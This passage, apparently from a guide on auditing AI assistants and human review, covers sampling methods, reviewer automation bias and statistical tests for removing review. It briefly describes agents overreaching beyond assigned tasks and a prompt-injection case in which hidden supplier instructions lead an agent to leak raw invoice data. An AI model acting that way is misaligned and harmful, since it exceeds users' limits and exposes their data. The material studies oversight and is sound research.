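This saving follows from a rule in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026), which used the method to compare machine-translation systems. When automatic scores are plentiful, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the automatic and human scores (in that paper, the differences in score between two systems). The checker's verdicts have a correlation of 0.49 with the human ones, so the share saved is roughly 0.49 squared, or 0.24. Because the correlation is squared, even a checker that tends to be wrong can save labels, since the method reverses its scores.

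### What the published tests saved

Zrnic and Candès tested active inference on data that was already fully labeled. They counted how many labels each method needed to reach the same precision.

| Quantity estimated | Labels saved compared with a plain random sample | Labels saved compared with a random sample plus predictions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
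| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relation between age and income in California | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between a structural and a chemical property of proteins | over 75% | 20–25% |

In three of the four tests, most of the saving came from the predictions, and less from choosing cases cleverly. An audit of released drafts would probably save much less overall, because errors in those drafts are rare and mostly ones the confidence signal missed, whereas approval of a politician is fairly easy to predict from a person's party and background.

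Suppose a checker can pick out the 800 released drafts that contain half of the shop's 160 silent errors. By a rough calculation, the shop would need about 4% fewer audits if it kept auditing at random and only added the checker's predictions. It would need about a fifth fewer if it also audited those 800 drafts about three times as often as the rest. The second approach is worthwhile, but it would cut the monthly audit bill by only a little over 300 euros.

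Automatic checks cost money too. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues derive the best split between a cheap automatic rater and an expensive human one. If every case has the same chance of a human rating, that chance should be

√[(*c*ₐ ÷ *c*ₕ) × *m* ÷ (*v* − *m*)].

An automatic rating costs *c*ₐ and a human rating costs *c*ₕ, *m* is the automatic rater's mean squared error, and *v* is the variance of the human ratings. If an automatic rating costs 4 cents, a human rating costs 4 euros, and *m* is half of *v*, people should rate 10% of the cases. As *m* approaches *v*, this share rises to 100% because the automatic rater no longer helps. In simulations, setting each case's chance of human rating individually was better than giving every case the same chance mainly when the automatic rater was much less accurate on some cases than on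 others.

### When overconfidence spoils the audit

When an audit uses the confidence signal to choose which drafts to check, errors in that signal can make the audit unreliable. Suppose the assistant puts the risk of error on one kind of draft at almost zero, so the shop selects each for an audit with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the assistant is often wrong on these drafts, most audits will miss the problem. When an audit finds an error, it adds nearly 1,000 to an estimated error count that should be about 160. The estimates are still right on average over many audits, but any single one may be useless.

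In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) found that active sampling for the Biden approval survey was less precise than choosing people at random when they trained the predicting model on little data. They also used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose texts for people to label for political bias, politeness and misinformation. The model was often overconfident, and the resulting confidence intervals were often wide.

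The usual remedy is to mix in some plain random sampling. If the shop spends half of its audit budget on drafts picked with equal probability, every released draft has at least a 2.5% chance of an audit, so no error found can count as more than 40 errors in the estimate. Li and colleagues use a first batch of labels to choose the mixture. They estimate how wrong the predictions tend to be, allow for a margin of error in that estimate, and search for the mixture with the lowest variance. In their tests, the result was essentially never worse than either plain random or active sampling, and sometimes better than both. The mathematical guarantee holds only for large samples, and a badly chosen margin can push the mixture too far toward either kind of sampling.

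*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) proposes to address this weakness by learning from the data how a model's uncertainty relates to the chance that an item is labeled, instead of fixing that relation in advance. But a shop that has never audited its released drafts has no data for this yet. A sensible way to start is to give every draft within a family the same chance of being audited, then use the first results to decide whether the scores should influence selection.

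### Releasing a few blocked payments

An audit works for refunds because a reviewer can look at the order and the photo and decide what the answer should have been. Some decisions leave nothing to check. For example, when a system blocks a card payment as fraudulent, the payment never happens, so the cardholder can't dispute it and nobody learns whether the block was right.

Stripe, an online payments company, dealt with this by letting through some payments it would otherwise have blocked. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat illustrates the problem with a model that blocks every payment scoring above 50 for fraud risk. A year after launch, engineers retrain the model in the same way on newer data, and it performs much worse in tests. The first model had blocked the most obvious fraud, so the second had no outcomes from those payments to learn from.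 Fraudsters may also have adapted, but in Manapat's account this doesn't explain so large a drop.

In the simplest version of the remedy, the system releases a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked and waits to see which ones cardholders dispute. Manapat gives an example with made-up figures. Of 1,000,000 payments, 900,000 score below 50 and go through, and 10,000 of them are fraudulent. The other 100,000 score above 50 and would normally be blocked. The system releases 5,000 of these, and 4,000 prove fraudulent. Since the sample is one in 20, the full 100,000 would have contained about 80,000 frauds. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. By the same estimate, it also blocks about 20,000 honest payments, which the company could not otherwise have counted.

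Releasing 5% of everything wastes money on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. A better rule releases many payments that score just above 50 and very few that score near 100, perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. Manapat suggests treating the deliberate fraud losses as a budget, such as 10,000 dollars a month, which the company should spend where it is least certain. For each payment, the software records the score, the chance of release, the model's recommended action and what happened. Engineers can use the same records to test any number of new models or cut-offs.

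Two practical problems came up. First, the estimates assume that cases are independent, but a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so the system should release or block the whole checkout session rather than each attempt. Second, some released payments had very large weights. When Stripe plotted the model's performance over a rolling 90-day window, the line jumped because a single payment with a weight of 10,000 could shift the estimate as it entered or left the window.

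### When a random release would be wrong

Auditing finished refunds endangers nobody, because the reviewer only looks at decisions already made, but releasing a blocked case exposes someone to the harm the block was meant to prevent. Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the people at risk have agreed to the risk.

Payment fraud passes this test fairly easily, since money can be repaid. But when a cardholder disputes a payment, the seller normally loses the money. A payment company that releases suspicious payments to improve its own model should cover the sellers' losses or get their agreement first.

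The case against random release is much stronger for bail. A court could learn how accurate its risk predictions are by freeing a few defendants whom judges consider dangerous, but anyone they went on to harm would not have agreed to the risk. The same objection applies to a hospital that skips treatment for random patients or a platform that publishes suspected images of child abuse. The platform's experiment would also be pointless, because a trained reviewer can judge a blocked image without anyone publishing it. An operator should always check whether blocked cases can be judged this way before it releases any.

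The child-abuse hotline in the previous section lacks outcomes for calls that nobody investigated. Collecting them would mean sending social workers to a random sample of families whom staff saw no reason to visit. This is less dangerous than ignoring serious calls at random, but it intrudes on those families. As De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, a visit may itself reduce the risk to the child, so the outcome might not show what would have happened without one.

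Randomising only near the cut-off is sometimes a fair compromise, because letting chance decide does little harm when experienced staff would split evenly on a case. But cases far from the cut-off still have no chance of release, so their error rate stays unknown.

### What bounds can establish without a random sample

Without a random sample, the operator can only calculate bounds, like the shop's 5% to 85%. This approach dates back to work by the economist Charles Manski in 1989. It requires no assumption about how the cases were selected, but the bounds are often too wide to be useful.

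The operator can narrow the range by making assumptions it is prepared to defend. The shop might assume that released drafts are wrong no more often than escalated drafts in the same family. There would then be at most about 1,490 silent errors (10% of 4,600 lost-parcel drafts, 40% of 2,100 damaged-goods drafts and 14.3% of 1,300 subscription drafts), and the overall error rate must then lie between 5% and 20%. This assumption requires only that the confidence signal does no worse than chance, but even that can fail, as it did for the heart models that ranked untested patients the wrong way round.

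Two versions of the assistant can sometimes be compared even when the bounds on their error rates are wide. If the new version changes only drafts that reviewers have already judged, the missing verdicts affect both versions equally, so the shop can tell which is better without knowing either one's true error rate. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) develop a much more general result for algorithms that should be both accurate and fair to two groups. The available data sometimes show that the current algorithm does not offer the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness. In those cases, Liu, Molinari and Velez can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

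Getting a single estimate instead of a range requires two stronger assumptions. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded features, those with known outcomes are no different from the others. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of a known outcome. A shop whose staff picked drafts for review by hand might estimate those chances from its records and use them as weights. The refund shop can't, because drafts above its cut-off have no chance of being reviewed.

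### Learning from strict and lenient reviewers

Differences between people can partly replace a random draw, as differences between judges did in the bail studies. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) explains what this approach can establish and what it has to assume.

Suppose a second shop has no fixed cut-off. Two clerks, Ana and Ben, decide which drafts get a full review, and the software assigns requests to them at random. Out of every 100 requests, Ana sends 20 for review and reviewers find 5 errors, while Ben sends 60 and they find 6. Assume there are enough requests to ignore chance differences. Because the assignment was random, the assistant's true error rate is the same for both clerks. Ben's results put it between 6%, if none of the 40 drafts he didn't send were wrong, and 46%, if all of them were. Ana's results alone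 would have allowed anything from 5% to 85%.

Even this modest result needs several conditions:

- **The assignment must be as good as random.** De-Arteaga and colleagues note that hotline staff on night or weekend shifts may get very different calls from their colleagues.
- The clerks must really differ in how much they send for review.
- The choice of clerk may affect only whether a draft gets a verdict, not what the verdict is. If Ben also judges drafts more harshly than Ana, some of his extra errors may not be errors.
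- Every kind of case must have some chance of review. If neither clerk ever sends small recurring charges, comparing the two reveals nothing about them.

An exact estimate of the overall error rate also requires assuming that the drafts on which the clerks differ are as error-prone as drafts in general. With two clerks, the formula from Chen and colleagues divides the extra errors Ben finds by the extra reviews he orders, which gives 1 ÷ 40, or 2.5%. The assumption clearly fails here, because Ben has already found errors in 6% of requests. Both clerks probably send the most doubtful drafts first, so Ben's extra reviews go to safer ones. Chen and colleagues describe the assumptions behind exact estimates as overly strong, and give bounds for when they fail.

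The 2.5% is still informative if Ben sends everything that Ana would have sent, plus 40 more, because it is then the error rate among those 40 drafts. If the 40 that neither clerk would send are no riskier than those, they contain at most one error, and the overall error rate is between 6% and 7%. But this assumes that the clerks can tell which drafts are doubtful, and a wrong refusal that is confident and well written may look safe to both of them. A random audit of even a few hundred unsent drafts would test that assumption directly.

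## How far can the reviewers' verdicts be trusted?

The 500 overturned drafts in the refund shop's log and the 8 errors in its audit were all identified by reviewers' judgment. Reviewers accepted 600 of the 700 drafts they saw on disputed subscriptions. The assistant may have been right all 600 times, or some reviewers may have stopped reading the drafts. The log doesn't show which, because a reviewer who misses an error makes the same entry as one who approves a correct draft.

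The same approval rate can come from very different error rates. If reviewers approve 97% of outputs, perhaps 3% are wrong and the reviewers catch them all, or perhaps 30% are wrong and they catch one in ten.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the programming agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many users approve requests by reflex, although it acknowledges that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands. The contrast with plans is weaker evidence of reflexive approval than it looks, because a user may reject a sound plan out of preference, which hardly ever happens with a command to list files.

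Interviewees in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) deliberately checked AI output less closely when the stakes were low or they were short of time. That can be a sensible use of attention, but an approval given this way is no evidence that the output was right.

Some users let an agent act without review, and others review its requests but can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents that work with users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, some of them to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

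### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

A planted error is a known wrong output that an operator shows reviewers to measure how often they catch one. Anthropic used this method in a coding study of 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run that command.

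Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, and about 5% refused after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, which the company then made the default for most users, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The vendor ran this study itself, and the results support a product decision it had made. The testers had none of their own work at risk, and each saw only one planted command. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, so tiredness may not explain the whole decline. Even if testers had caught three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still have approved most of them.

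Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. A model graded the harm, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions. But he has doubts about the automated check and asks for more independent confirmation that it stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

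### When people write the rules in advance

People who tire of prompts could instead set rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond the assigned task, for example by reading the user's private messages.

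Each participant used one of three permission systems. Those using the third system began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Permission system | Participants | Overreach prompts approved | All overreach that went through |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The person approves every action | 34 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
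| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 44 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| The person's own rules allow, block or ask | 35 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant was about to act. They then approved two thirds of the overreach they saw. Only people who had chosen "ask" were prompted, so the three approval rates aren't strictly comparable. The last column covers all seven actions for every participant, including actions that the rules allowed or blocked automatically, and the rule-writers still let the most through. Yan recruited some rule-writers after random assignment had ended, but the gap was similar without them. The experiment doesn't show why the rule-writers were so lenient.

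Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many people would welcome that. But before the task, participants had said what the assistant should never do on its own. The rule-writers later approved 24 of the 56 prompts they saw for actions they had ruled out. Participants reported a high sense of control under all three systems, so a reviewer's feeling of control is poor evidence that the review works.

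People who had to approve each action in Yan's study stopped about 60% of the overreach, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Several differences could explain the gap. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, the prompts were in plain language, and supervising was the participants' only job. Anthropic's testers were busy with code and saw a single bad command among many harmless ones.

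### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice instead of checking it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. A reviewer who accepts the assistant's claim that the cracked lamp shows wear makes an error of commission. If the customer also mentioned a second broken lamp, a reviewer who doesn't notice that the draft leaves it out makes an error of omission.

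The bias is much older than language models. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review of aviation, medical and military research that traced the bias to how people divide limited attention. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object.

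Estimates of how often wrong AI advice leads reviewers to abandon a correct judgment depend heavily on which cases researchers count. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with an AI's help. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 560 assessments include ones in which the advice was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among those in which the expert was right and the advice was wrong.

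Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured that rate directly. Forty-six physicians answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer in 35% of cases. This happened in 15 of 23 cases when the physician thought a source supported the AI's answer, and in 2 of 25 when none seemed to. The gap is large, though there were few cases. A refund draft that quotes the shop's returns policy might mislead reviewers in the same way.

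### Missing what is rare

People are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Researchers call this the prevalence effect and have found it in airport baggage screening and in reading medical scans. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images, even though they knew the proportion in advance. As cancerous cells became more common, students missed fewer and raised more false alarms.

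Reviewers at the shop overturn 40% of the escalated damaged-goods drafts but only 10% of the lost-parcel ones. If the prevalence effect applies to refunds, their verdicts are least reliable for lost parcels, the family that looks easiest. A better assistant would make the problem worse, because reviewers would see even fewer wrong drafts.

### Telling reviewers that the model was unsure

An operator can tell reviewers that a case reached them because the model was unsure, and can show or hide the model's answer. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested these options on 198 people who looked for animals in wildlife-camera photographs. A model had deferred on all 80 photographs. With no message, participants were right 58.4% of the time. When told only that the model had deferred, they were right 61.9% of the time, perhaps because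 they concentrated harder.

Showing participants the model's prediction lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. The drop came from photographs that the model had got wrong. When participants saw the prediction but weren't told that the model had deferred, they were right on only 41.9% of these photographs, which is worse than guessing.

A later study found that a warning can change the kind of mistake people make. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients with breathing failure. A model scored three possible causes for each patient. The table covers the causes for which the model's score was mostly wrong.

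| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 62% | 31% |
| The model's scores | 50% | 41% |
| "The model defers to you" in place of the score | 55% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong scores recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians still missed more of the needed treatments than they did without AI. They could still see the model's scores for the other causes, and may have taken a missing score to mean that the patient didn't have that condition. Clinicians who had used such tools before seemed to avoid most of this problem, though the study was too small to be sure.

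The shop's reviewers know that a case was escalated and see the assistant's draft. The two studies suggest that hiding the draft at first could help, but that reviewers need to know what a missing draft means. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other tasks, so the shop should try the change on part of its own queue first.

### Where review works

Reviewers do better when the screen shows them what they need. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the action are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

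The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of approval prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
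| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from arranging it around the consequence could be due to chance. The better prompts also took about twice as long to judge as the short description.

Half of the requests were harmful, a much higher share than in normal work. If only 20 in 1,000 were harmful and people using the best prompt made errors at the same rates, they would reject about 15 harmful requests and about 139 legitimate ones. About nine in ten rejections would therefore be mistakes.

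In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians using the AI corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Bondi and colleagues also cite a 2020 study of child-maltreatment hotline staff by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova. A risk score changed how the staff screened calls, but they still recognised many of its mistakes.

### Correcting the count for imperfect reviewers

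If an operator knows how often its reviewers make mistakes, it can correct an observed error rate. Sensitivity is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers recognise as wrong, and specificity is the share of correct drafts that they accept. The observed error rate mixes errors that reviewers caught with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

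true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The shop's auditors found errors in 2% of the released drafts they checked. The table shows what this implies for all 8,000 released drafts under different assumptions about the auditors.

| Wrong drafts caught | Correct drafts wrongly rejected | True error rate | Silent errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0% | 2% | 160 |
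| 50% | 0% | 4% | 320 |
| 50% | 1% | about 2% | about 160 |
| 50% | 2% | 0% | 0 |

If auditors catch half of all errors and raise no false alarms, the shop has 320 silent errors a month. The review queue then catches 500 of 820 errors, or 61%, instead of the 76% estimated from the audit.

False alarms matter so much because nearly all the audited drafts are correct. If auditors wrongly rejected only 2% of correct drafts, false alarms alone could account for all eight of the errors they reported. The shop can check this by having a senior colleague review those eight drafts again, which costs 32 euros at the normal price of a review. Missed errors are much harder to find because they could be in any of the other 392 drafts.

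The formula needs good estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the shop plants 20 errors and auditors catch 10. The 95% interval for their sensitivity runs from about 30% to 70%, so even if the 2% were exact and there were no false alarms, the number of silent errors could be between about 230 and 530. With 100 planted errors and 50 caught, the range narrows to about 270 to 400. If reviewers reject correct drafts as often as wrong ones, their verdicts contain no information about errors, so the formula's denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

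An accurate overall rate can also hide poor individual verdicts. In an experiment by Epping and colleagues on a commercial labelling platform, 20% of the cells to be labelled were cancerous. In the standard arrangement, individual annotators missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the normal ones. An annotator who missed 37% and wrongly flagged 12% would label about 22% of all cells cancerous, which is close to the true share, but more than four in ten of those cancer labels would be wrong.

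### Better planted errors

The catch rate for planted errors applies to real errors only if the two are equally hard to spot, and errors a manager invents may be too obvious. Cases that a model gets wrong are often harder for people too. In the wildlife study, people who saw no prediction were right on 66.3% of photographs the model had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had got wrong. The shop should therefore build its planted errors from the assistant's own past mistakes, with the customer's details changed, and make sure that no planted draft can reach a customer. It also needs some drafts known to be correct, to measure false alarms.

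Planted errors can improve reviewers' work as well as measure it. On the labelling platform, a third of the images had known answers, and annotators got feedback on these. When Epping and colleagues raised the share of cancerous cells among these images from 20% to 50%, annotators missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. If the shop gives similar feedback, the catch rate it measures may hold only while it keeps planting errors.

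### A verdict before the model's answer

Automation bias can't affect a verdict that the reviewer reaches before seeing the draft. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI advice when they decided first. The refund audit already works this way, because auditors decide each request from scratch. For escalated cases, the shop could ask reviewers for a verdict, then show them the draft and let them change their verdict. If the log keeps both verdicts, the shop can count how often seeing the draft led reviewers to correct a mistake and how often it led them to make one.

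Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer doesn't solve the problem by itself. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, and they still gave up a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, makes a related proposal. According to the Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy, a person would have to state their reasons or assumptions before approving something, though not for every small decision. This would slow reviewers down, so the shop might use it only for large refunds.

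### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch half of all errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 75%. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same errors. A second check added little in Anthropic's experiment, where the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and the human testers refused only 6 of those 116.

Majority voting can make verdicts less accurate. In the student experiment where individuals missed just over half of the cancerous cells on average, the majority verdict of seven people missed even more. A vote improves accuracy only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on the cases being judged.

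Epping and colleagues got better results by asking for probabilities. On the labelling platform, a majority vote among nine annotators giving yes-or-no answers missed 28% of cancerous cells. When annotators gave probabilities and the researchers corrected these against the images with known answers, the average of nine corrected probabilities missed about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Nine reviews of one refund request would cost 36 euros, so the shop could afford this only for a small set of reference cases.

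### Later outcomes and limits on volume

The shop can check a verdict against later outcomes, such as the carrier's tracking records for lost parcels, without needing another reviewer. It can then compare reviewers by how often the records contradict their verdicts.

Reviewers' workload also needs a limit. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that when reviewers tire, a system is safest if it escalates only some of its cases, because each extra case makes them more likely to approve the next one without thinking.

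This could happen in the refund example. If the shop's reviewers now catch every wrong draft they see, they stop 500 a month. If they reviewed all 10,000 requests, they would see about 660 wrong drafts, and review would cost 40,000 euros instead of 8,000. If the extra work cut their catch rate below about 76%, they would stop fewer wrong drafts than they do now. The shop could look for the point where the catch rate falls that low by planting errors at different times in a shift and recording how many cases the reviewer had already handled.

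## How much evidence justifies removing review from a task?

An operator can stop reviewing a task when the errors that reviewers would have caught cost less than the reviews. It never knows the error rate exactly, so it also has to decide how sure it needs to be. If it sets the standard before looking at the results, it can't bend the standard to fit them. A sensible order is:

1. Define the task family by features that staff know when a request arrives. The evidence has to come from the cases that would lose their review, because a clean record on drafts with high scores is weak evidence about drafts with low ones.
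2. Set the highest acceptable error rate, and list separately any error too serious to average with the rest. For ordinary refunds, the rate is the 8% at which a review pays for itself. Sending one customer's bank details to another belongs on the separate list.
3. Choose the test: how many cases to check, how many of them may be wrong, and when staff will look at the results.
4. Run the test, then remove review, keep it or collect more evidence.
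5. Keep auditing a random share of the released cases.
6. Before review stops, write down which audit result will bring it back and who will act on it.

The calculations below assume that reviewers' verdicts are right, except where they say otherwise.

### What a clean record proves

The shop's audit of 230 released lost-parcel drafts found no errors. If a share *p* of all such drafts is wrong, a random sample of *n* drafts contains no errors with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the more surprising a clean sample would be. The shop can rule out, with 95% confidence, every *p* that would make a clean sample less than 5% likely. The limit is the *p* for which

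(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 230 clean drafts, the limit is 3 ÷ 230, or 1.3%, which would still allow about 60 silent errors a month among the 4,600 released drafts. (The audit's two-sided interval reached 1.6% because it left only 2.5% for each end.)

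If the sample contains errors, it has to be larger to support the same claim.

| Errors in the sample | Drafts needed to show a rate below 8% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 36 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 58 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 77 | 628 | about 6,300 |

The evidence is cheap when a mistake costs 50 euros. If a mistake cost 4,000 euros, the break-even error rate would be 4 ÷ 4,000, or 0.1%, and the shop would need about 3,000 drafts without a mistake to justify removing review. Collecting them at 230 audits a month would take 13 months and cost 12,000 euros.

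Even a good assistant would probably fail that test. If its true error rate were 0.05%, half the limit, it would complete 3,000 drafts without an error only 22% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the shop would have to audit about 19,400 drafts and accept up to 12 errors. An operator should do this calculation before starting the audit, because a test that a good system usually fails wastes the budget.

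Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine such trials, advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the shop's auditors notice only half of all errors, the upper limit from the formula doubles. In that case, 230 drafts with no reported errors rule out only error rates above about 2.6%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes 6,000 drafts instead of 3,000.

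The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. If one carrier's tracking fault produced 100 of the 230 lost-parcel requests, the assistant may have got all 100 right for the same reason, in which case they count for much less than 100 separate successes.

### Why repeated checks let bad work pass

Suppose the assistant gets 8% of a family's drafts wrong. A test of 36 drafts that allows no errors would pass the family 5% of the time. But a manager who wants to end review may start a new count after every error and stop at the first run of 36 correct drafts. Over 230 audits, that manager would pass the family about 62% of the time.

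Repeatedly testing data as it accumulates has a similar effect, even if nobody restarts the count. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, from 1978, gives the figures for a trial of two equally good treatments. A single test at the usual 5% level finds a false difference 5% of the time. If the researchers test more than once and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises to 8% with two tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred, and a false result is certain with unlimited tests.

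One remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and make each test stricter. If the shop plans four looks, it can allow each a 1.25% chance of a false pass, which keeps the total at or below 5%. The family would then need 53 clean drafts at the first look instead of 36. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends planning looks this way for clinical trials, but that companies running online experiments usually find it impractical. A shop with a live dashboard has the same difficulty.

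A confidence sequence removes the need for a schedule. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at one sample size chosen beforehand. With a 95% confidence sequence, there is a 95% chance that every interval contains the true rate, from the first case to the last. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, show that the operator may stop for any reason, or continue past the planned end, without losing this guarantee. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones. In one of their examples, the width stayed within twice that of an ordinary interval as the sample grew 100,000-fold. This is a modest drawback with a large sample, but halving an interval's width usually takes about four times as many cases.

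For a yes-or-no decision, the shop can keep a running score instead. The score starts at 1. Each correct draft multiplies it by 0.98 ÷ 0.92, or about 1.065, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.02 ÷ 0.08, or 0.25. Each factor is the probability of that result at a 2% error rate, which the shop would be happy with, divided by its probability at an 8% error rate. The family passes when the score reaches 20.

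If the true rate is 8%, the average factor is 1 (0.92 × 1.065 + 0.08 × 0.25), and if the rate is higher, the average is below 1. In either case, the score doesn't tend to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks it. Statisticians call such a score an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to decide when to stop evaluating a language model, and *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) uses them to decide when a system that repeatedly generates and checks answers may release one.

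A family passes this test after 48 drafts with no errors, and each error adds about 22 to the number of correct drafts it needs. If the shop had chosen the test before its audit, lost parcels would have passed at the 48th draft. Subscriptions, with six errors in 65 drafts, would have scored about 0.01.

Automatic checks can reduce the human work here too. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines a language model's judgment of every case with human audits of randomly chosen ones, and keeps the audits within a long-run budget. The operator can stop the audits once the confidence interval is narrow enough. The method assumes the cases come independently from a fixed distribution.

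### Choosing a cut-off with a guarantee

So far the shop has tested a group of drafts defined by a cut-off it had already set. It may also want to lower the cut-off and release more drafts. If it tries many cut-offs on the same data and picks the one that looks best, it will tend to favour one that did well by chance.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each possible cut-off as a separate hypothesis. The operator first sets the highest error rate it will accept among released cases, and the chance it will accept of passing a cut-off that exceeds that rate. It then takes a random sample of cases with known answers, called calibration data. For each cut-off, it calculates how likely the sample would be to contain so few errors if the true error rate were too high. If that chance is small enough, the cut-off passes.

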